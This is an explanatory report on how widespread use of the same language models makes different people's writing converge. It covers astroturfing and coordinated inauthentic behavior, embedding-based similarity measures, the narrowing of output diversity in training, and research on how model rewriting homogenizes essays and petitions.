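# Correlated speech from shared language models: when many people write alike and nobody organised it

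## Correlation and coordination: the question and the concepts it needs

Correlated speech is text by different people that is more alike than if each had written alone, because a common influence acted on them all. One such influence is the language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. Many people now use the same few models to draft reviews, petitions, social media posts and comments to government bodies, and the results can resemble an organised campaign even when nobody organised one. This is a problem for anyone who receives such texts in bulk, because similar messages have long been a standard sign that somebody is faking public support.

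Suppose a town council receives a thousand similar messages opposing a new bypass. One person could have sent them all from fake accounts. An advocacy group could have written a form letter that a thousand supporters signed and forwarded. Or a thousand residents who have never met could each have typed a line about the bypass into the same chatbot and sent what came back, perhaps after changing a few words.

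The council may be unable to tell which of these happened by reading the messages. Form letters usually match word for word, so the most suspicious-looking pile might come from a thousand real supporters. The operator of the fake accounts has good reason to vary the wording and can ask a language model to do it. The fake messages will then look much like those from the residents who used the chatbot.

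The ambiguity is older than language models. The word "astroturfing", meaning organised activity that passes for spontaneous public support, goes back to a remark by the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received a flood of letters against a plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He compared the letters to artificial grass and called them "generated mail". Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, with some doubt about its accuracy. They ask whether the alcohol lobby wrote and posted them all or wrote them for citizens to sign and post, since Bentsen could not have told which from the letters alone.

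Four facts separate the council's three possibilities, and all four are about the people behind the messages.

| | Fake accounts | Form letter | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the accounts? | One operator | Each supporter | Each resident |
| Are the identities real? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a plan? | Yes, the operator's | Yes, the group's | No |
| Who chose the position? | The operator | The group, and each supporter who agreed to sign | Each resident, if the request stated one; otherwise partly the model |

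The bottom right cell is the awkward one. A resident who types "write an objection to the bypass" has chosen a side, but if they type "write to the council about the bypass", the model's text may take one anyway.

Outsiders can rarely observe any of these facts directly. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, divides coordinated behavior into actors, actions and intent. Actions are typically visible and hard to falsify, but actors can misrepresent who they are and conceal what they want, so observers have to infer identity and intent from what the accounts do.

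### How many people write with a model

OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg story that DoNews (2026) relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The company had put the number at 900 million in February. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, used files that OpenAI released in October to show that writing made up 21.4 percent of consumer requests in September 2026, down from 34.1 percent in July 2024. Because the number of users has grown, the number of writing requests may well have risen anyway.

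The category covers translation, summaries, fiction and private messages, and much of that never reaches a public forum. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of an earlier study, reports that writing help meant drafting and especially editing, which leaves more of the user's own text in place than drafting from scratch does. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage, and the company expects it to understate business use.

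### Agreement without communication

When it starts to rain, people along a street open their umbrellas within seconds of one another. Each person is responding separately to the same rain, so their behavior matches without anyone signalling to anyone else.

News can make people's writing more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, studied comments in two political forums on Reddit around 30 events in US politics. In the week of an event and the week after, comments from separate discussion threads became more alike, by 1.3 to 2.1 times the typical weekly deviation, and the effect had gone by the sixth week. The rise disappeared when they removed the week's dominant topic from the measure, so people were discussing the same thing but had not started to sound like one another.

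A shared model can supply the words as well as the topic. In an invented example, 5 percent of unaided writers would open a letter to the council with "I am writing to express my deep concern", and a model opens 80 percent of its drafts that way. Two unaided residents would both use the phrase 0.25 percent of the time. Two residents who send the model's drafts would both use it 64 percent of the time, even though the model writes each draft independently.

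A well-documented real case comes from programming. Programmers often set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps come out the same on every run. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied public code submissions to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, roughly 42 percent of the submissions that set a seed used the number 42 (the matching figures are a coincidence), already a programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9 percent did. The number was already becoming more popular before chatbots arrived, so the timing alone is weak evidence that they caused the rise. But Burtch held the contestant and the contest constant, and found that code with comments that looked fully machine-written was 12.5 percentage points likelier to use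 42 than code with comments that looked fully human. Burtch calls this pattern "coordination", although the programmers didn't need to agree on anything with one another.

Coordination in its ordinary sense is narrower and means that people or accounts act together by plan, instruction or agreement. One way to tell it from correlation is to imagine cutting off contact between the participants. The form letters would stop if the advocacy group lost touch with its members, but the letters from the thousand residents with the chatbot would be just as similar even if the residents couldn't reach one another.

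Mannocci and colleagues define coordination more broadly, to include what they call non-orchestrated coordination, such as some viral trends, in which people converge because they watch and imitate each other. Strangers who use the same model are even less connected, since none of them needs to have seen what the others wrote.

### Coordination and authenticity are separate properties

In this literature, accounts are authentic if the people behind them are who they present themselves to be. A resident who sends a model's draft under her own name is authentic in this sense. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, treat coordination and inauthenticity as independent, which gives four combinations.

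- **Coordinated and authentic.** In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they had no intention of attending. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its rules, because they used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. Supporters who sign a form letter belong here too.
- **Coordinated and inauthentic.** A single operator, or "botmaster", commands a network of automated accounts that post almost simultaneously.
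- **Uncoordinated and inauthentic.** One person runs one fake account, for instance to praise their own restaurant under an invented name.
- **Uncoordinated and authentic.** A thousand residents write under their own names with the help of the same model.

"Coordinated inauthentic behavior", the platforms' term for organised deception by networks of accounts, requires both properties at once.

Campaigns, including those that use form letters, have sponsors as well as participants. Alloing and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the public is authentic and whether the sponsor is sincere, meaning open about its role. Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens in favor of glass bottles, has real supporters, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers and its website does not make that plain. The reverse was true of tweets that supposedly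 came from Amazon employees opposed to a union. The sponsor was obvious, but it was doubtful that the voices were really those of employees. The Canadian telecommunications company Bell failed on both counts in 2014, when it encouraged its staff to post favorable reviews of its apps and hid its role, for which it paid a fine. A shared model ordinarily has no sponsor in this sense, because its maker supplied the words without asking anyone to send them to a council.

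### Wording, arguments and stance

Two messages can be alike in their wording, their arguments, or their stance (the position they take on the question), and they can easily be alike in one of these but not another. "The bypass will bring lorries past the school" and "Think of the children who walk to class along that road" make nearly the same argument in different words. "The bypass will bring jobs" and "The bypass will not bring jobs" share almost all their words but take opposite sides of a point. Two residents can also both oppose the bypass for different reasons, one to protect the school and the other to protect newts.

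Reviews divide the field in similar ways. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, separate language, perspective and reasoning. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays may converge in their claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing, and that this can happen while each essay gets better.

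The distinction matters because evidence of similarity at one level does not establish it at the next. Burtch compared Kaggle submissions by the literal text of their code and by the method the code carried out. After ChatGPT's release, the text of submissions to the same contest grew steadily more alike, but the trend in how similar their methods were did not change significantly. Contests with more signs of AI use did have slightly more similar methods, though this effect was about half as large as the one on the text.

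Burtch's explanation is that people's work becomes alike in the choices they leave to the assistant and stays diverse in the ones they specify. A Kaggle contestant, for example, tells the assistant which algorithm to use but lets it name the variables. If the same holds for the council's mail, residents who state their position and leave the rest to the chatbot will produce similar wording, and probably similar arguments, whichever side they take. Arguments may converge more in letters than methods did in code, because Kaggle contestants can win a prize by being different and residents have no such incentive.

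### How researchers measure likeness

Nobody can read every pair in a collection of a thousand messages, which contains 499,500 pairs. Most large studies therefore turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

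The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Three messages might have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each has length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products: 0.8 for the first pair, 0 for the first and last, and 0.6 for the remaining pair. The average, 0.47, is the mean pairwise similarity. If all three writers pass their messages through one model, the embeddings might move to (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The three scores would then be 0.94, 0.80 and 0.96, and the average would rise to 0.90.

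A similarity score means little without a baseline. Liu and Shu measured random pairs of Reddit comments from the same collection with three embedding models and got averages of 0.924, 0.520 and 0.111. Length also affects the score. When they cut 20,000 long comments to ten words each, the first model gave an average of 0.904; at 150 words, the same comments averaged 0.968. A forum can therefore appear to be converging when its members have only started writing longer posts. Embeddings also measure stance poorly, because messages for and against the bypass are both about the bypass.

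### Richer texts that are more alike

By most measurements, current models use a more varied vocabulary than people do, despite the common complaint that machine-written prose has a poor one. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compared models with human texts of the same kind and found a more varied vocabulary in the models' output in all 72 comparisons. Some of that gap may come from differences in length, but it held for email, where the lengths were close. One model, Mistral Large, ranked in the middle for variety and still scored 91.2 on the benchmark's measure of repeated openings. Older models did worse. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT-3.5 used fewer unique words than people did, and later work in which instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the variety of words but narrowed the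 variety of sentence structures and meanings.

Both can be true because variety within a text is different from variety between texts. Suppose one resident writes "Stop the road. Save the park. Stop the noise." and another writes "Our kids walk here. Our kids play here." Each text repeats words. The first has six different words out of nine, and the second has five out of eight. The two texts have no words in common. After a model improves them, they read "Protect our neighbourhood's green space and children's safety" and "Safeguard our neighbourhood's green space and children's health". Now neither text repeats a word, but they share six of their eight words.

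In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, using one model and one hidden prompt for every user. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares countries that had the tool with Australia, which got it eleven weeks later. Access to the tool raised the typical petition's vocabulary score, the ratio of unique words to all words in a moving window, by 0.049, or 6 percent. It also raised the mean pairwise similarity between petitions by 0.056, from an average of 0.240 before the tool. Petitions became about 50 percent longer too, and Liu and Shu list the study among those whose design is exposed to the length problem, so part of the rise in similarity may be an effect of length. A reader can notice the richer vocabulary in a single petition but has to compare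 many petitions to see the similarity.

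## Why many people who ask one model get similar text

A language model writes each reply from scratch, and chance plays a part in nearly every word. Two residents who send it the same request about the bypass will still tend to get much the same letter, because the odds are the same for both and training has made some wordings much more likely than others.

### How a model chooses its words

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but whole words are enough to explain the process. At each step the model takes the request and the text so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The software then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its words:

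$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the word at position $t$.

Suppose a model has written "I am writing to express my" in a letter, and the next word will be "concern" with probability 0.80, "opposition" with probability 0.15 or "dismay" with probability 0.05. If two residents' letters both reach this point, their next word will be the same with probability 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 0.67.

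Temperature is a setting that makes the odds steeper or flatter before the software picks. It raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "concern" rises to 0.96, and at 2 it falls to 0.59. A high temperature also raises the probability of the thousands of words that would make no sense at that point, so the text eventually becomes incoherent. Many systems therefore add top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90 percent. In the example it would drop "dismay".

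Chat apps rarely let ordinary users change these settings. The residents' odds differ mainly because they type different requests and because some products add stored information about the user.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many real choices a model has at each step. Their "branching factor" is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For a single step it is

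$$B=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

and for a whole text they average the entropy over the words before taking the exponential. Twelve equally likely words give a branching factor of 12, while the three words in the example give about 1.8. Yang and his co-authors compared Llama models, which Meta publishes, before and after the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Tuning cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value, and at the start of a reply the drop could be from 12 to 1.2. This helps to explain why sampling settings have so little effect on chatbots. When one word holds nearly all the probability, flattening the odds still leaves it well in front.

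### What training does to the odds

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then tune it in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests with good answers. In preference tuning, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Many add a last stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check.

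Preference tuning can narrow the output even if the judges make no mistakes. Suppose they like letters about children's safety slightly better than letters about traffic noise. The model then gets the highest average score by writing about safety every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that maximising the average score amounts to searching for the one highest-scoring text, and that nobody would want a model that could write only that text, even if it really were the best.

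Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting probability of a text, $r(x)$ its score and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

If two openings are equally likely at the start and one scores 0.2 higher, the higher-scoring one ends up with 55 percent of their combined probability when $\beta$ is 1, 88 percent when it is 0.1 and 98 percent when it is 0.05. When the penalty is weak, the model therefore almost always picks one opening over the other, even if the judges only mildly prefer it.

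Raters' preferences also encourage similar text. According to research reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, so a letter that reads like other letters scores higher.

Preference tuning is only part of the explanation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

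| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The developers fine-tuned the Think version on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and lost more of its variety later, in preference tuning. Both ended with about the same amount of variety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the developers started Instruct from the already narrowed Think version, and Karouzos and his co-authors did not run experiments that changed only the data.

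Tuning also made the answers better. In a creative writing task, a judge model preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. The Think version's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, yet their spread in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Change.org petitions showed the same pattern of richer texts that are more alike.

Some of the narrowing may begin earlier, in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that tuning mostly reveals habits a model has already picked up there. They fine-tuned a small base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they meant to test. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the tuned model kept returning to one comparison for each. They then tried to plant a new comparison by adding a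 single example that began "Time is a sandwich", but the model still called time a river in 48 percent of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to pick it up, but only one copy of a plausible one.

Fortier and her co-authors also tested base models, which have had no tuning. When prompted only to complete a metaphor about time, the models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, 87 percent of one model's answers compared time to a river, and 85 percent of another's compared it to a thief. Yang and his co-authors similarly found that base models' branching factor fell as soon as they were given a short opening in a chatbot's style. The experiments by Fortier and her co-authors cover only five topics, and their fine-tuning experiments use a single small model,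 so the claim that tuning cannot introduce new habits is less well supported than the claim that it brings out old ones.

### How alike the answers are

The best-known measurement is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries, meaning requests with many good answers, from a public archive of chatbot conversations. For 100 of these queries, they generated 50 answers from each of 25 models. In 79 percent of the model-query pairs, the mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8.

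Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Paraphrasing a query did not prevent such overlaps, which matters for the council's mail because residents will word their requests differently.

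The main example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request "Write a metaphor about time". When Jiang and colleagues plotted all the answers on a two-dimensional chart, they formed two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models, most of them newer, and used a language model to identify what each of the 750 answers compared time to. River appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, behind sculptor and pickpocket. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, river reached 90.2 percent and weaving 3.3 percent. The answers therefore consist of one dominant comparison and a long tail of rare ones rather than two groups, but this is hardly more diverse. The two-dimensional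 chart was misleading because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more, and in the new data the best two captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

Time is also a favorable example for showing convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and in samples of 100 answers each, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time but only 23 percent of those about nature.

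### What a similarity score needs beside it

Two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike whoever writes them, because they share a topic, a language and usually a length and format. A fair baseline has to share all of these too. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with the score for answers to unrelated queries, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. They now describe that figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

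For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified these pairs with algorithms that group embeddings, and 0.70 when they used a language model to read the answers.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
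|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model that read them | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the grouping of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues measured them | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and their ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. A score above 0.8 does not prove that two answers share an idea, since a fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs in general do so two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter test.

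Even the stricter test uses only text by models. If all chatbots share a manner of writing, it raises the scores in every row, and measuring by how much would require answers by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid online workers, but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. They point out that, without that comparison, the river may dominate because the models have collapsed onto one idea or because they are reproducing a human habit that goes back to Heraclitus.

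Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared people with many models on a different kind of task, standard creativity tests. They found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for the structure of the responses. This makes it less likely that models merely match the human spread of answers, but the study didn't measure how varied people's metaphors for time or letters to a council would be.

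### Two users and one river

Of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 617 gave a single metaphor, and 85.1 percent of those were rivers. If two people ask separately and each gets one metaphor, the chance that both get the river is

$$0.851^2\approx 0.72$$

For ten people, the chance that every one of them gets it is about 20 percent.

These figures pool 15 models. People who use the same model will on average match at least this often, because models differ and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Suppose one model always wrote "river" and another wrote it 70 percent of the time. Two people who each picked one of them at random would both get "river" about 72 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent if they shared one model picked at random.

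How much of this similarity is correlated speech depends on what the two people would have written without the model. If 40 percent of people would choose a river anyway, two of them would match 16 percent of the time, and the model would account for the other 56 points of the 72 percent match rate. If 85 percent would, two of them would match about 72 percent of the time anyway, and the model would account for none of it. Nobody has measured how many people would choose a river unaided.

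A letter to the council involves many choices of this kind, so the letters would be similar but not identical. Suppose there are ten separate choices, such as the opening, the first argument and the closing request, and two residents match on each with probability 0.72. Their letters would agree on about seven of the ten on average, but on all ten only about 4 percent of the time. Copies of a form letter normally match on all ten.

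### When people use different models

If residents split their requests between several companies' models, the letters should differ more, but how much more depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. They scaled each measure so that 1 means answers from two models differ no more than two answers from one model, and 0 means they differ as much as answers picked at random across all prompts and models. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, which makes the models look almost interchangeable. A measure of shared wording scored 0.341, and the models' standard opening and closing phrases scored 0.115 and 0.101.

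So two residents with different chatbots may well raise the same points, but their texts are much less likely to begin and end the same way. Embeddings capture less of this similarity than human readers notice. When Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated only moderately (0.417) with how similar people found the meaning, and not significantly with how similar they found the form.

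The trend also depends on the choice of measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings and found that models' outputs had become less diverse over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues also found, using embeddings, that the distance between models fell by 10 percent from 2024 to 2026. But the distance rose by 9.6 percent when they matched answers sentence by sentence, and it rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Their trend data come from 15 open models, mostly small ones, whose sizes varied from year to year, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. If the pattern holds for those systems too, whether people share the same model matters more than it did in 2024.

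Why would rival companies' models resemble one another at all? There are three likely causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Developers train their models on much of the same public web text. Fortier and her co-authors tested base models, which had not yet been tuned, from three developers. Given a chatbot-style opening, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. That fits a common source, but the researchers did not examine the training collections in detail, and a preliminary check suggested that a phrase's frequency in the collection does not by itself predict which comparison a model will use most.

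**Similar tuning.** Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, through their tuning. The average distance between the models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning, and then to 0.164. This is direct evidence that tuning can bring two models closer. However, the Allen Institute for AI tuned both, and rival companies' tuning may have less in common.

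The practice of training language models on one another's output is well documented. Karouzos and his co-authors list the models that supplied examples for Olmo 3, including DeepSeek-R1 and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers have also traced at least one particular habit to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* recounts how Hamilton and Mimno connected a model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. How much of the likeness between the big commercial models comes from training on one another's output is unknown, because the companies don't publish their training data. Jiang and colleagues leave the question of causes open for the same reason.

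The narrowing within a single model is on firmer ground, because researchers can compare the same model before and after tuning.

### Remedies that change the sampling or the request

The easiest remedy would be to change how the software picks words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's, and so allows a higher temperature without gibberish. This produced fewer near-identical answers, but 61 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, and they concluded that developers also need to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the test was uninformative, because the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no gain in diversity when properly analysed. There is also a more general reason to expect little from this approach, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot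 Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points out. Settings of this kind can only rework next-word probabilities that training has already fixed.

Changing the request works better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. Each rewording produced greater embedding diversity than the plain prompt in at least about 80 percent of comparisons. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled one measure of variety in the pooled answers, from 13.8 to 44.8. Among the answers that the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. The researchers did not test the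 quality of the answers.

In another technique, verbalized sampling, a user asks for five letters with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on behavioral science, found that models tend to describe the spread of answers in a human population more accurately than they reproduce it when asked repeatedly for one person's answer, and verbalized sampling takes advantage of this gap. The probabilities may be unnecessary, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the valid answers to simple questions, and the version with probabilities covered 87.2 percent.

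Both methods were designed for people who want many answers, but a resident writing a letter wants only one and has no reason to ask for five and pick one at random. If she reads all five and picks the one that sounds most like a proper letter, she may reintroduce the preference for familiar text that narrowed the model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a company could instead add such instructions to the hidden prompt that goes with every request.

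### Remedies that change the model

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of variety during training. The standard tool is a penalty for straying from the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows theoretically that this penalty preserves diversity but reduces accuracy on the training tasks. If the starting model is poor, staying close to it also preserves its mistakes.

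The Olmo 3 results show that keeping a model's output diverse can come with much lower accuracy. The RL-Zero versions kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, against 93 percent for Think. Instruct, which was tuned on examples from more sources, recovered a median of 40 percent of the variety lost in Think's fine-tuning, but later stages removed most of the gain. If Fortier and her co-authors are right that the habits come from pretraining, more varied tuning examples will not get rid of them.

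A newer approach repairs the model after tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, back into the tuned model. In tests on open-ended questions with three families of models, this gave more varied answers than the fully tuned versions while keeping a high share of them correct. Combining it with verbalized sampling increased the variety further.

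Other researchers train the model to produce variety on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special markers in the input, each of which prompts a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) has a similar aim, and in mathematics and programming it kept a model's attempts varied during later training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning let them become alike. Variety in those subjects means different routes to a correct solution. This is easier to reward than different reasons for opposing a road, because a computer can check the solution.

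## How much of the model's draft survives in what people publish

A resident writing to the council can edit a language model's draft as much as she likes before sending it, or write the letter herself and ask the model to improve it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and let them choose how to use it. Twenty-eight of the 55 took less than 40 percent of their text from the model, including 12 who took none. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

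How much of a published text is the writer's own depends on whether she asks the model for a full draft, a rewrite of her own text, or only corrections.

### A full draft from a short request

A resident who asks only for an objection to the bypass leaves the reasons, their order and the tone to the model. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev compared 2,200 college admissions essays by people and by ChatGPT. Each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional ChatGPT essay, even after the researchers adjusted the prompts and settings to increase variety.

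If a writer's request to a model doesn't state a side, the resulting text may not express the writer's stance either. In the happiness experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people who had no model. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 30 to about 51 percent.

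The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns as the unaided ones, and they argued more from statistics and expert opinion and less from personal experience. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with the result as those who wrote alone, and reported struggling just as much.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but Abdulhai and colleagues report heavy and light users separately. Light users' essays were spread out much like the unaided ones, which could mean that light use does no harm or that people with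 something to say use the model lightly.

### Rewriting one's own text

A resident who asks a model to improve her page about the bypass has already chosen her points. To test what happens to many people's texts when models polish them, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They used neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text".

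The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures that include how often words repeat and how far apart grammatically linked words stand. They compared the variance of the scores before and after a model rewrote the texts. The variance fell by 21 to 50 percent. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. In the main results, which cover two requests, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, request and type of text. The exception was Llama 3, which raised the variance of the abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when asked to improve syntax and grammar.

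This shows only that the texts became more alike in complexity. Two stories can have the same complexity score without sharing a plot or phrase.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess these traits from original texts and then ran it on the rewrites. For speeches in the US Congress, its score for guessing the speaker's party fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would score 0.490. Across all the traits, the average drop was six points. The errors leaned in particular directions, and the software more often labelled Republican speakers as Democrats after a rewrite. A council trying to learn about its correspondents from how they write would learn less, and some of its conclusions would be wrong.

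The content survived much better, according to the same researchers. They compared the embedding of each rewrite with that of its original, and 87 percent of the cosine similarities were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated how well the rewrite kept the information, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3.

The three models date from 2022 to 2024 and were several generations old when *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The effect persists in newer models, but it varies with what the writer asks for. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* reports a test in which GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, rewrote 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College. The researchers made three requests: to improve the essay, to improve its argument in specific ways such as adding counterarguments, and to "Rewrite in your own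 way".

Variation in how the essays held together fell by 70 to 78 percent, but the essays varied more in their range of perspectives. The specific request also made them vary more in depth of argument. GPT-5, a language model from the same family, scored all these features, so the results depend on one company's models for both writing and judging.

### Asking only for corrections

Correction looks like the safest use of a model, because the writer has finished thinking before the model sees the text. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could see how people revised the same drafts with the same advice. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of request,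 from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

The students made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays the same way, into a part of the embedding space where no student's essay had been. The shifts were largest when the researchers asked the models to complete or expand the essays, but they remained when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar fixes.

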